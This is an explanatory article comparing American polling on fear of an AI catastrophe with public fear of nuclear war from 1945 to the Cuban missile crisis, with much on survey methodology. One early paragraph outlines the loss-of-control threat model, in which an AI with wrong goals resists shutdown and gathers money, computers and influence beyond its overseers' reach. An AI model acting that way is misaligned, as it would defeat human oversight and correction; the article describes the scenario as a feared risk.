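# Public fear of an AI apocalypse compared with earlier fear of nuclear war

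## What is feared, and how polls measure it

Pollsters have asked people about nuclear war since the 1940s. Since 2023 they have also asked repeatedly whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Scientists, company executives and journalists often compare the two dangers, but the polls do not easily show whether the public fears them in the same way or to the same degree, because pollsters have put different questions to different kinds of sample. Most of these polls are American.

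An extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Poll questions about "the end of humanity" often leave respondents to guess whether the pollster means extinction or a catastrophe that at least some people survive.

### The two dangers

A nuclear war would kill first by blast, heat and fire. The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, the only nuclear weapons ever used in war, killed between 150,000 and 246,000 people, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Radioactive dust, called fallout, would then drift downwind and sicken people far from the targets. The third stage, nuclear winter, could reach countries that nobody had bombed. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Pugwash's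 meeting summary, *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), lists falling temperatures (in some scenarios by more than in the last ice age), less rain, ozone loss and damage to fishing, which would otherwise replace some of the lost food.

It is uncertain how severe a nuclear winter would be. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, found major uncertainties at every step from explosion to famine, and it did not assess fallout. A United Nations panel will report on the same subject in 2027.

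Even grim nuclear war scenarios usually leave survivors. A war and nuclear winter that killed 90% of the world's population would leave about 800 million people alive. *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* quotes the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who thinks it very unlikely that humanity would die out as a direct result, even with wrecked infrastructure and a changed climate. Leaving such damage aside, she estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can test them.

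The two main AI catastrophe scenarios are loss of control and misuse. In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Developers train a system towards certain goals but cannot check exactly which goals it ends up with. The usual argument is that a system with the wrong goals has a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve them while switched off, and a reason to gather money, computers and influence. If it is also more capable than the people overseeing it, they will fail to stop it. In a misuse scenario, people stay in control of the AI and use it to do harm, for instance by designing a pathogen.

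People who fear losing control of AI tend to speak of extinction, while people who fear nuclear war speak of mass death. A hostile and capable AI system might seek out survivors, which a bomb does not do. Critics reply that every step of this argument is speculative, and there has been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima to help poll respondents picture the outcome.

### What pollsters ask

Perceived likelihood is how probable a respondent says an event is, in words ("somewhat likely") or as a percentage. People who follow AI call their own percentage for an AI catastrophe their p(doom). Concern is how worried respondents say they are about a danger the pollster names. Salience is how often they think about the danger unprompted, and pollsters often measure it by asking for the most important problem facing the country. Efficacy is the belief that one's own or collective action can reduce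 the danger. Reported behaviour is what people say they have done about it, such as marching, giving money, writing to a politician or storing food.

Psychologists have sometimes combined several beliefs and feelings into one score. The main example is nuclear anxiety, the fear of nuclear war and its consequences. Michael Newcomb's 1986 questionnaire measured it with fifteen items, including how likely people thought nuclear war was within ten years, whether the threat of war depressed them, and whether it made them reluctant to raise a child. People with quite different mixtures of beliefs and feelings could therefore all score high.

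One belief can produce very different answers to different poll questions, so it is important to keep the measures separate. For example, an imaginary American, Ann, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A pollster asks her four questions, and a newspaper reports her answers as if the whole country had given them.

| Question | Ann's answer | Headline |
|---|---|---|
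| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Not very likely | Few expect AI to end humanity |
| How concerned are you about the possibility that AI will end the human race? | Very concerned | Americans alarmed by AI extinction threat |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? | The cost of living | AI barely registers with voters |
| What have you done about the danger from AI in the past year? | Nothing | Public shrugs at AI |

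Ann's answers are consistent. A one-in-twenty chance is "not very likely" in ordinary English, but it is far more risk than she would accept to board a plane. The cost of living troubles her every week. She may have done nothing because she thinks a letter from her wouldn't change anything, which is low efficacy, or because she never thought of writing one. The behaviour question does not distinguish between these reasons.

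Ann's 5% is realistic, too. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, found that the median US estimate of the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, was 5%. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction deserved the highest priority, so by that standard Ann is right to name another problem first.

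In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a sample of 2,444 US adults several kinds of question, and the answers could support either an alarming or a reassuring news story. It estimated that 22% of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next ten years. About 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects. Asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

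### Worried about the odds, or about the outcome?

The question about concern is the hardest to interpret. Shortly before that survey, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might have been reporting how probable they thought that outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

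People who disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe can give a pollster the same answer. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million may say he is "very concerned" about "the possibility that everyone dies" because it would be the worst thing that could ever happen, while someone who puts it at 40% may say so because he thinks it could well happen. A respondent who has never thought about AI may also say "very concerned", because any other answer would sound indifferent to everyone's death. Answers based on how bad the outcome would be, or on not wanting to seem indifferent, probably push the totals up.

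The question about daily worry was meant to avoid this ambiguity, and it produced a lower figure, 28%. This suggests that the ambiguity may have raised the earlier figure, since one might expect a question about all of AI's negative effects to find more worried people. But the sample and the answer scale also changed, so the 18-point gap does not measure the effect of the ambiguity alone.

### How solid is a percentage?

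People's numerical estimates of extinction risk can change greatly with how the question is asked. *Forecasting Existential Risks* reports a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran during its 2022 forecasting tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to fill in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

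Perhaps neither answer reflects a real belief, because many respondents probably had no number in mind until they were asked for one. People seldom see percentages below 1% in daily life, so a question that asks for a percentage may raise their estimates, while a list that includes lightning strikes may lower them.

The answer options also matter. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reviews an earlier study in which the lowest available answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents could not give an estimate of one in a million. Two other surveys it reviews used identical wording and had more than 200 respondents each, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%.

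The figure reported from a poll also depends on the choice of average. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

Verbal scales are no more reliable. YouGov's respondents rated an asteroid as a more likely cause of extinction than AI, yet 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of extinction by asteroid is about one in a million. Respondents who answer "somewhat likely" in such a poll are not stating odds.

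### Who answers, and how seriously

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and writing to them. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, many of whom signed up through an online advertisement and receive a small reward for each survey. The pollster weights their answers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. If people who enjoy online surveys also read more about AI, for example, the result will be biased without the pollster knowing.

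Opt-in polls are still popular, and for elections they can be about as accurate as traditional polls. They are much less accurate at measuring belief in extreme claims, because some panel members click through without reading to collect the reward, and others give absurd answers for fun. If 80 people in a sample of 1,000 say yes to everything, and half of the other 920 sincerely hold an opinion, the poll reports 54% instead of 50%, a small error. If only 1% of the other 920 hold it, the poll reports about 9%, which can make a fringe belief seem common enough to be news.

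In December 2023, a poll by YouGov and The Economist found that a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The poll was opt-in, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew put the same question, word for word, to its own random sample, the figure was 3%.

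*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) measures how often respondents give bogus answers. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents and mixed in four trap questions to which almost everyone's true answer would be no. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up. Nine per cent said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two ever existed, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 1,963 people, or 18%, answered yes to at least one trap question.

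The people caught by the traps also distorted the rest of the survey. Before Mercer removed them, 7% of the sample said yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, a combination hardly any honest person could produce. Afterwards, the share fell to 1%. (In a 2023 Pew study, it was 8% in opt-in samples and between 1% and 2% in probability panels.) Respondents also favoured answers near the top of the list by 7 points on average, which fell to 3 after the screening. On a scale that starts with "very concerned", this habit would make respondents seem more concerned than they are.

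Pew's survey did not ask about AI or nuclear war, so the effect of bogus respondents on polls about extinction can only be inferred. Even if YouGov's sample had contained the same proportion of bogus respondents as Pew's, and all of them had claimed to be concerned about AI ending the human race, about a third of the honest respondents would still have said they were concerned. Small figures, such as the 4% who named AI as the likeliest cause of extinction, are more vulnerable to bogus answers. Rethink Priorities removed people who failed its attention checks, but Mercer warns that many checks of this kind miss most bogus respondents. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) rests on only 300 online participants, and its author concedes that some did not take all the questions seriously.

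Embarrassment could instead lead polls to understate fear, if people who expect an AI apocalypse hide it to avoid sounding irrational. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to estimate the share of Americans who think AI is at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. The gap might reflect a little concealment, or people may just be bad at guessing what others believe.

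To show that fear has grown or faded, pollsters have to repeat the same question, with the same answer options and the same kind of sample. In the spring of 2023, within weeks of each other, surveys found that 9%, 22% and 44% of Americans thought extinction from AI reasonably likely. The first question set a limit of ten years, the second a limit of fifty, and the third, from YouGov, had no limit and a different answer scale. Because the questions differed, the figures do not show a fivefold rise in fear.

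## 1945 to 1961: atomic scientists' warnings and the expectation of a third world war

American pollsters in the 1940s and 1950s asked about the bomb and world war, but seldom if ever about human extinction. For the first five years after Hiroshima, the evidence on public fear comes from letters, newspapers and scattered polls. From 1950, Gallup repeated a question about world war often enough to show how expectations rose and fell.

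### First reactions

President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. That evening the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn warned that someone could soon use an improved version of the weapon against the United States. Two days later the Milwaukee Journal printed a map of Milwaukee overlaid with circles showing the extent of Hiroshima's destruction. A woman in Pelham Manor, New York, who had just given birth to her second son, wrote that she had spent most of the week in or near tears and at moments regretted bringing children into such a world. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) collects these reactions and concludes that most Americans felt apprehension rather than joy.

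Most of the scenarios Boyer quotes had survivors, although he calls this a fear of extinction. The Chicago Tribune pictured survivors hiding in caves, and the New Republic imagined scattered remnants of humanity on the edge of civilisation. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch came closer to describing literal extinction when it suggested that science might have left the earth to the ants.

Editors and letter writers may also have been more frightened than other people. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), which draws on more than 500 opinion surveys, cites a Gallup poll from that same month in which 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. People who approved could still have dreaded another atomic bombing.

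### The scientists' campaign

Some of the people who had built the bomb tried to turn this dread into policy, and they had begun before Hiroshima. In June 1945 the Committee on Political and Social Problems, a group of scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, told the government that they felt a duty to raise the political dangers of atomic power. After the war, scientists founded the Federation of American Scientists, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and, in 1946, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. The Emergency Committee, chaired by Albert Einstein, raised money to educate the public.

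The atomic scientists asked for international control of atomic energy. They argued that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb and that there was no defence against it, so the only safe course was for no nation to own one. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which the US government published in March 1946, explained how this might work. An international agency would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could produce material for bombs. Any country caught mining or refining uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, and the others would have time to respond before it had a weapon.

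Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Serious negotiation had ended by the end of 1946.

The scientists tried to frighten people. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize winner, began an article in Collier's magazine in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you," and added that he and all the scientists he knew were frightened themselves. A Chicago radio station described an atomic attack on the city, after which troops closed Chicago and let nobody return. A 1947 Reader's Digest article gave the toll of an imaginary explosion in New York as 389,101 dead or missing. Boyer shows that the campaigners frightened people deliberately. The office manager of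 the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and to add some science.

The best-known book of the campaign was *One World or None*, by 17 scientists, generals and commentators. TIME's *World War III Preview* recommended it to Americans who had "almost forgotten the atomic bomb". One contributor, the chemist Irving Langmuir, thought the Soviet Union might have a bomb in three years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had told a Senate committee that it would take 20 to 60 years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, so Langmuir was about right. Urey was less accurate in predicting, as TIME summarised his chapter, that Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before any bombs fell.

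The Doomsday Clock also dates from this campaign. Chicago scientists had founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. For the cover of its June 1947 issue, the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, drew a clock face with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. She later said she had picked the time because it looked good. The clock came to represent experts' judgment of how close the world was to catastrophe. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands to three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the Soviet atomic test, and to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear devices.

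### How many people were worried?

That June 1947 issue also included an article on how Americans felt about the bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1947). Eberhart (1947) reported on surveys from June and August 1946, before and after the US Navy's well-publicised atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. Of the people interviewed, 98% had heard of the bomb, and few doubted its power. When asked how worried they were about it, half said they were not worried at all, and only a quarter said they were worried.

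Only one in seven of the people who were not worried about the bomb said that there was no real threat, for instance because the United States alone had it. Most of the others said that they were busy, that worrying would not help, or that it was somebody else's job, reasons that would fit almost any distant problem. "I let the government worry about it," said one person who knew that the bomb could wipe out cities. "Let it come," said another, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel and had everything he needed.

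These people had low efficacy, as the term is used in polling, and low concern. Some may have been hiding their fear from the interviewer or from themselves, and Eberhart thought a threatening incident would quickly change their answers. But this evidence suggests that the scientists had not terrified the country by the summer of 1946, although Urey's article and *One World or None* had already appeared.

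Many people also expected science to provide a defence against the bomb. In a Gallup poll two months after the war ended, 53% said the United States could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs and 22% said it could not, according to Lyons in *Facing Fear in America*. In Eberhart's survey, well over a third believed that the country would have a defence before anyone else had the bomb. They reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the weapon could also invent a defence against it.

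### Why fear did not bring international control

Boyer's explanation is that the scientists taught only half the lesson. They expected frightened citizens to demand the abolition of atomic weapons. But those who distrusted the Soviet Union could equally well decide that the safest thing was to have more and bigger bombs than anyone else, and Boyer thinks most did. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. A year later Rabinowitch, who had been a leading campaigner, wrote that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out.

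Several people had foreseen the problem with frightening the public. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the scientists' campaign to emphasize what nations could achieve together. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that people would stop listening if the scientists kept trying to alarm them. David Lilienthal, co-author of the control plan and by then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years, and that people scared out of their wits could not think.

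Boyer goes too far when he says that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood were "rooted in the very terror" that the scientists had cultivated, although he grants that Soviet policy and American anti-communism also helped to defeat their campaign. Half of the people Eberhart's interviewers spoke to said they were not worried. The public attitude that most harmed international control, opposition to sharing the "secret" of the bomb, was older than the campaign. Graham's polls show that between 60% and 79% of Americans held this view from August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, until pollsters stopped asking regularly in October 1946.

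Opinion did harden on some points. In the autumn of 1945, 48% opposed building more bombs, and during 1946 the figure fell to about a third and then to a quarter. The wording changed between these polls, so Graham trusts the direction of the change but not its size. The share who expected the Soviet Union to cooperate with the United States also fell, from an average in the high 40s during the later war years to the mid-30s from October 1945 to the end of 1946, and the low 20s after that. This loss of trust seems a more likely cause of the demand for bombs than articles in Collier's.

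There is also evidence that fear could push people towards negotiation. After Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, public support for arms talks rose, and more than 60% of Americans were willing to stop making bombs as part of an international agreement. Many apparently preferred a deal but wanted a larger arsenal if there wasn't one.

Rabinowitch's "half-educated" is nevertheless a good description of what Eberhart found, since many people had learned the scientists' facts without drawing their conclusion. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for. Most of those who could opposed giving it control of the bomb, because they took this to mean handing the secret to foreigners. Yet many of these opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon anyway.

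Graham puts more of the blame on politics. In his account, pressure from the public and from Britain pushed a reluctant administration into opening talks. Large majorities supported international control in general, and 77% wanted the international body to be able to punish people who tried to make nuclear weapons. But opponents of control read the polls more carefully than supporters did, and they kept the debate focused on the secret of the bomb, where the public agreed with them. During the negotiations, Baruch's team was already preparing Americans for a Soviet refusal.

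Graham thinks the scientists also lost credibility because many of those who had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima went on to lead the campaign for control and spoke openly about their opposition, while the public overwhelmingly approved of the bombing. In an informal wartime poll at the Chicago laboratory, only 15% of respondents had favoured using the bomb in whatever way would make Japan surrender, and most of the rest wanted some kind of demonstration first.

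### Civil defence and Project Candor

When the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, U.S. officials expected hysteria at home. None came, but Graham argues that this expectation was a major reason they decided to enlarge the atomic stockpile and build the hydrogen bomb. If he is right, officials' overestimate of public fear did more to speed up the arms race than the fear itself.

Truman set up a federal civil defence agency at the end of 1950, and over the following decade Americans got used to sirens, shelter signs and an emergency radio system called CONELRAD. Schoolchildren practised crouching under their desks. The message, roughly the opposite of Urey's, was that an atomic attack would be dreadful but people who prepared could survive it. Richard Gerstell's *How to Survive an Atomic Bomb* (1950) was so cheerful about this that Boyer calls it grotesque.

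The drills probably didn't calm anyone. Boyer says that when he asked American audiences in the 1980s for their nuclear memories, they talked about sirens and school desks more than about anything except Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. He argues that attempts to protect civilians have unsettled Americans more than the weapons themselves. His evidence is informal, but the idea is plausible, because even children who had never read about the Soviet arsenal had to get under their desks.

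In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower considered telling the public more about the arms race, as government advisers had recommended. His administration planned Project Candor, also called Operation Candor, a series of short radio and television talks titled "The Age of Peril". Officials would explain the Soviet threat and describe some of America's strength. Eisenhower hoped that informed citizens would support heavy spending on weapons and that the Soviet government would also take note.

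One of the advisers was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. His hopes had shrunk by then. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled an early impression that the bomb might end great wars.

The plan ran into the same difficulty the atomic scientists had met seven years earlier. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, objected to giving people grim facts before the government could say what it would do about them. Others saw that calling the campaign "Candor" would suggest the government had not been candid before. Eisenhower replied that a free government needs a well-informed public, but the administration dropped the broadcasts. In December he instead gave the public the hopeful half of the message in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, which proposed that countries work together on nuclear power,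 medicine and farming.

Fear did eventually change policy on a smaller matter, nuclear testing. From 1954, American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific spread fallout far beyond the test sites, and scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. Boyer credits the resulting alarm with a crucial part in the 1963 treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. The campaign against testing had advantages over the 1946 campaign because the danger was already in people's milk and the remedy did not require Americans to hand over their bombs.

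### "Another world war"

Throughout the 1950s Gallup asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. The results below are from *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003).

| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1950 | 65% | 20% | 15% | US "will find itself in" a world war |
| March 1951 | 76% | 16% | 8% | US "will find itself in" a world war |
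| October 1953 | 56% | 27% | 18% | "likely to get into" a world war |
| April 1957 | 35% | 49% | 17% | "best guess" |
| August 1959 | 19% | 56% | 25% | "likely to get into" a world war |
| September 1961 | 53% | 34% | 13% | "likely to get into" a world war |

The first two readings were taken during the Korean War, which began in June 1950. By March 1951, Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea, and three people in four expected a world war. But in July 1951, only 26% thought it would come within a year.

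The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, and relations between the two powers improved somewhat in the late 1950s. The share of Gallup's respondents who expected a world war reached its low of 19% in August 1959, the month in which Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that they would visit each other's countries. Relations worsened in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. Gallup's figure was 34% that month and 47% in July. It fell to 32% by March 1961, then rose to 53% in September, the month after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall.

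Smith links the rise after 1959 to the U-2 incident and Berlin, but the answers sometimes don't match events. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, showing that it had rockets that might reach America. In November 34% expected a world war, about the same as in April. A year later Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. When the deadline ran out in May 1959, the figure was 23%. In October 1959, just after Khrushchev's friendly tour of the United States, it jumped to 31%, and the share of "don't know" answers rose from 25% to 37%. These changes may be due more to that particular survey than to the public mood.

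The wording changed too. In 1950 and 1951 Gallup asked about a world war within the next year and then added, "How about the next 5 years?" People who had just said no to the first question may have found it easier to say yes to the second. In 1957 respondents were told that everybody hoped there would not be another world war, and were then asked for a "best guess". This new wording probably made little difference, because the usual wording produced almost the same figure seven months later.

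The change in 1953 is harder to judge because the question's wording also changed. In April, 46% expected a world war under the old wording. In October, 56% did under the new wording, although the Korean War had ended in between. The Soviet Union had also tested a hydrogen device in August, so the increase could be real or could come from the new wording. A change of wording is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 76% to 19%, and the rise to 53% occurred while the wording stayed the same.

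Public expectations of war did not follow the Doomsday Clock. The Clock stood at two minutes to midnight from 1953 until January 1960, while the share of people expecting a world war fell by more than half. The Bulletin then moved the hands back to seven minutes, and they were still there in September 1961, when most Americans expected a world war. By April 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, 24% did. Rabinowitch was judging the long-term prospects for peace, while Gallup's respondents were probably thinking about the news.

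### What people expected of an attack

Gallup asked about a world war, so a yes was not a prediction of the end of humanity, or necessarily even of a nuclear war. But most Americans thought the next big war would be fought with nuclear weapons. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of the surveys, the psychologist Fiske (1986) reports that between 63% and 79% held this view whenever pollsters asked from 1946 onwards. If 63% held it in March 1951, when 76% expected a world war, then at least 39% of the public must have held both beliefs. The true share was probably higher, but Gallup's question is not enough to determine it.

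Even those who expected a nuclear war mostly expected the country to survive. Fiske cites a 1954 study by Stephen Withey, in which 68% thought that the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Withey's respondents put the odds of another world war at about 50/50. They talked about panic, low morale, food shortages, and idle factories and trains afterwards, which suggests that they expected to live through it. It was easier to believe in military protection when an attack would have come by bomber, because fighters could shoot down at least some bombers, while nobody could yet stop a missile.

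Some people were much more frightened than that. In about 1961 Gallup asked whether fear of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans. Lyons reports that 30% described a general dread, 11% said it was hard to plan for the future, and 10% were pessimistic and unsure that they would wake up alive each day. The question's wording implied that people had such fears, which may have encouraged them to mention some. Still, the year before, 72% had favoured a law requiring every community to build public bomb shelters, which suggests that many expected some people to survive a nuclear war. Fiske found that about 40% of Americans in the 1950s rated their own chances in a nuclear war as poor, a share that rose to about 70% by the early 1980s.

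## October 1962: the public mood during the Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy told Americans on television that the Soviet Union had put long-range nuclear missiles in Cuba. He demanded their removal, announced a naval blockade to keep out more weapons, and spoke of a nuclear war in which even victory would be "ashes in our mouth". Gallup had for years asked Americans whether they expected a world war within five years, and that week one seemed possible within days. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

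Many Americans remember those days as a time of terror. Smith quotes someone who was a child then, and whose parents moved the child's bed into their room because this might be "the last night we ever spend alive together". The political scientist Richard Neustadt said that Harvard students were "literally scared for their lives". According to the publisher's summary of George's *Awaiting Armageddon* (2004), an estimated ten million Americans fled their homes, and millions more prepared shelters and emptied the shelves of supermarkets and gun shops. Ten million would be roughly one in nineteen of the country's population of about 186 million.

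The surveys suggest that the country was much calmer. But the most detailed one covered only two small communities in Illinois, and its interviews began when the crisis was nearly over.

### The Illinois interviews

The National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey institute at the University of Chicago, happened to have data from before the crisis. In March 1962 it had tested a questionnaire about happiness and mental health in four Illinois communities. When the crisis began, it sent interviewers back to the most prosperous and the most economically depressed of the four, where 1,126 people had answered in the spring. The interviewers spoke to 547 of those people again between Saturday 27 October and 4 November. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz, 1963) gave the first account of the results, and Smith reanalysed them four decades later.

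NORC interviewed the same people in March and October, which prevented at least one serious mistake. The people it reached in the first two days of the October round were unhappier than those it reached later, but they had also been unhappier in March. The difference was therefore not evidence that spirits rose when the danger passed. The early group tended to be older, poorer and less educated, and interviewers had found them at home more easily.

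### What people thought, felt and did

In the October interviews, 79% of respondents said they had heard Kennedy's speech, and 80% could explain that he had acted because of Soviet missile bases.

| | Spring 1962 | October–November 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the atomic bomb or fallout on their minds | 27% | 65% |
| Had death on their minds | 37% | 29% |
| Felt nervous or tense | 51% | 54% |
| Very happy, all things considered | 23% | 28% |
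| Positive feelings (average score, 0 to 12) | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Negative feelings (average score, 0 to 24) | 5.7 | 5.8 |

The first row shows by far the largest change. (Smith's text also gives the spring figure as 28%.) Money, health, work and all the other personal topics on NORC's list were on fewer people's minds than in the spring. Thoughts of death also became less common, which is odd if people believed they might die that week.

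The interviewers had read that list aloud, so people only had to agree that they had thought about the bomb. NORC also asked an open-ended question about what had bothered people or been on their minds most. By Smith's count, 41% mentioned Cuba, but fewer than 3% talked about surviving a war.

Some respondents were frightened. A 43-year-old woman was sure that bombs were coming, although she gave her interview the day after Khrushchev backed down. A 34-year-old mother had bought supplies for her basement because her children had brought home a typed list of what a family of four should store. Others sounded more angry than afraid. A 68-year-old man wished he had Khrushchev on top of a bomb and "could pull the string".

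Only 11.5% of the sample said they had done anything, or avoided doing anything, because of Cuba. This included the 4%, about 22 people, who had taken some step for their safety or survival.

The two scores for feelings are harder to interpret. The positive score counts how often in the past week people had felt on top of the world, excited or interested, pleased with something they had accomplished, or proud of a compliment. All four feelings became less common between March and October. Caplovitz thought the crisis might have dampened people's spirits, but he also noted that winter was coming. March was his only baseline, and he called using it a dubious assumption.

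The negative score covers eight experiences, including boredom, loneliness, anger over trifles and having too much to do, but not fear. The nearest item is feeling "vaguely uneasy about something without knowing why", which doesn't fit people who knew the crisis was the reason for their unease. Someone who was scared of the missiles but neither bored nor lonely could therefore get a low score. Caplovitz wrote that any anxiety the crisis caused had largely slipped through "the sieve of the NORC questionnaire".

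Smith did find a rise in drinking. Of those who answered, 21% had been drinking more often than usual and 4% less often. These figures exaggerate the difference because NORC asked only people who had had a drink in the past week, which left out anyone who normally drank but had stopped that week. Smoking also rose, but by less, with 15% of smokers smoking more and 9% less.

### Who worried

NORC wrote the October questionnaire so hurriedly that it forgot to ask people directly how worried they had been at the height of the crisis. Caplovitz instead inferred worry from four signs. The first two were mentioning the crisis in answer to one open question and mentioning it in answer to another. The third, reported by 54%, was having felt disturbed, on hearing Kennedy's proposals, that things had got so bad. The fourth was saying that one's acquaintances were very worried and that one felt the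 same way. About half of the sample showed at least two of these signs, and Caplovitz classed them as worried.

Women worried somewhat more than men, and people with children at home more than people without. People over 60 worried least. Anxious people were more likely to worry about Cuba, but there is little sign that the crisis made them more anxious in general. The worried half had more headaches, dizziness and similar symptoms than the rest in October, but 48% of them had already reported two or more such symptoms in March, compared with 46% in October.

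Most of those who worried still supported Kennedy. 87% of the sample said they had been glad of the firm action when they first heard his plans, and 7% said they had thought it unnecessarily risky.

### How far the calm can be trusted

The main weakness of the Illinois study is its timing. NORC began interviewing on the sixth day of the public crisis, and Khrushchev backed down on the seventh. Only 76 people were interviewed in those two days. The rest answered when the United States seemed to have won or clearly had won. The questions covered the past week, so the answers should reflect some of the earlier fear, but relief may have made people forget it or play it down.

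Fear seems to have been higher a few days earlier. Of all respondents, 54.5% said they were less worried than when they first heard the news, and 6% said they were more worried. Among those who had finished high school, Caplovitz classed as worried 65% of the people interviewed in the first two days and 47% of those interviewed in the last four, although the first group included only 34 people. He thought his interviewers would have found more worried people if they had started sooner.

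The John F. Kennedy Library's *Kennedy Library Releases New Report on Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), a press release for Smith's study, claims too much when it says that the public was not terrified at any point in the crisis and "showed grace under pressure". Nobody interviewed these townspeople on the Tuesday or Wednesday after Kennedy's speech, when the blockade was new and it was unclear what Soviet ships would do.

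The sample also came from a small Illinois community, which was an unlikely target, so its residents had less reason to leave home than people in New York or Washington. It would have missed anyone who fled the cities. It would also have missed local people who fled, since interviewers could not question someone who had left town, and they reinterviewed fewer than half of the original residents. The study therefore cannot disprove the estimate of ten million. Still, only 4% of the sample took any safety measure, so it is hard to believe that 5% of the whole country left home unless people in the cities behaved very differently.

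Evidence from students, some of it from the worst days of the crisis, is closer to the popular memory. *US Students Concerned, Fearful* (1962), published in The Harvard Crimson two days after the speech, reported that every student newspaper editor interviewed said students were worried about the draft and thought war very possible soon. A reporter at Michigan had "never seen students so concerned and upset", and the mood at Berkeley and Columbia was similar. But editors at Yale, Princeton and Swarthmore said their students did not think nuclear war was imminent, although a few at Yale had reportedly left for Vermont. According to the Crimson, students generally felt that total war was unthinkable and would not happen.

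Michigan researchers Mark Chesler and Richard Schmuck questioned 69 students picked at random from introductory psychology classes. According to *Kubakrisen och studenterna* (Törnqvist, 1964), a summary for Sweden's psychological defence board, 52% admitted having felt frightened, worried or helpless when Kennedy announced the blockade. That is close to the 54% in Illinois who had felt disturbed, so the students and the townspeople may have differed less than the quotations suggest. However, the questions differed, and being disturbed is milder than being afraid.

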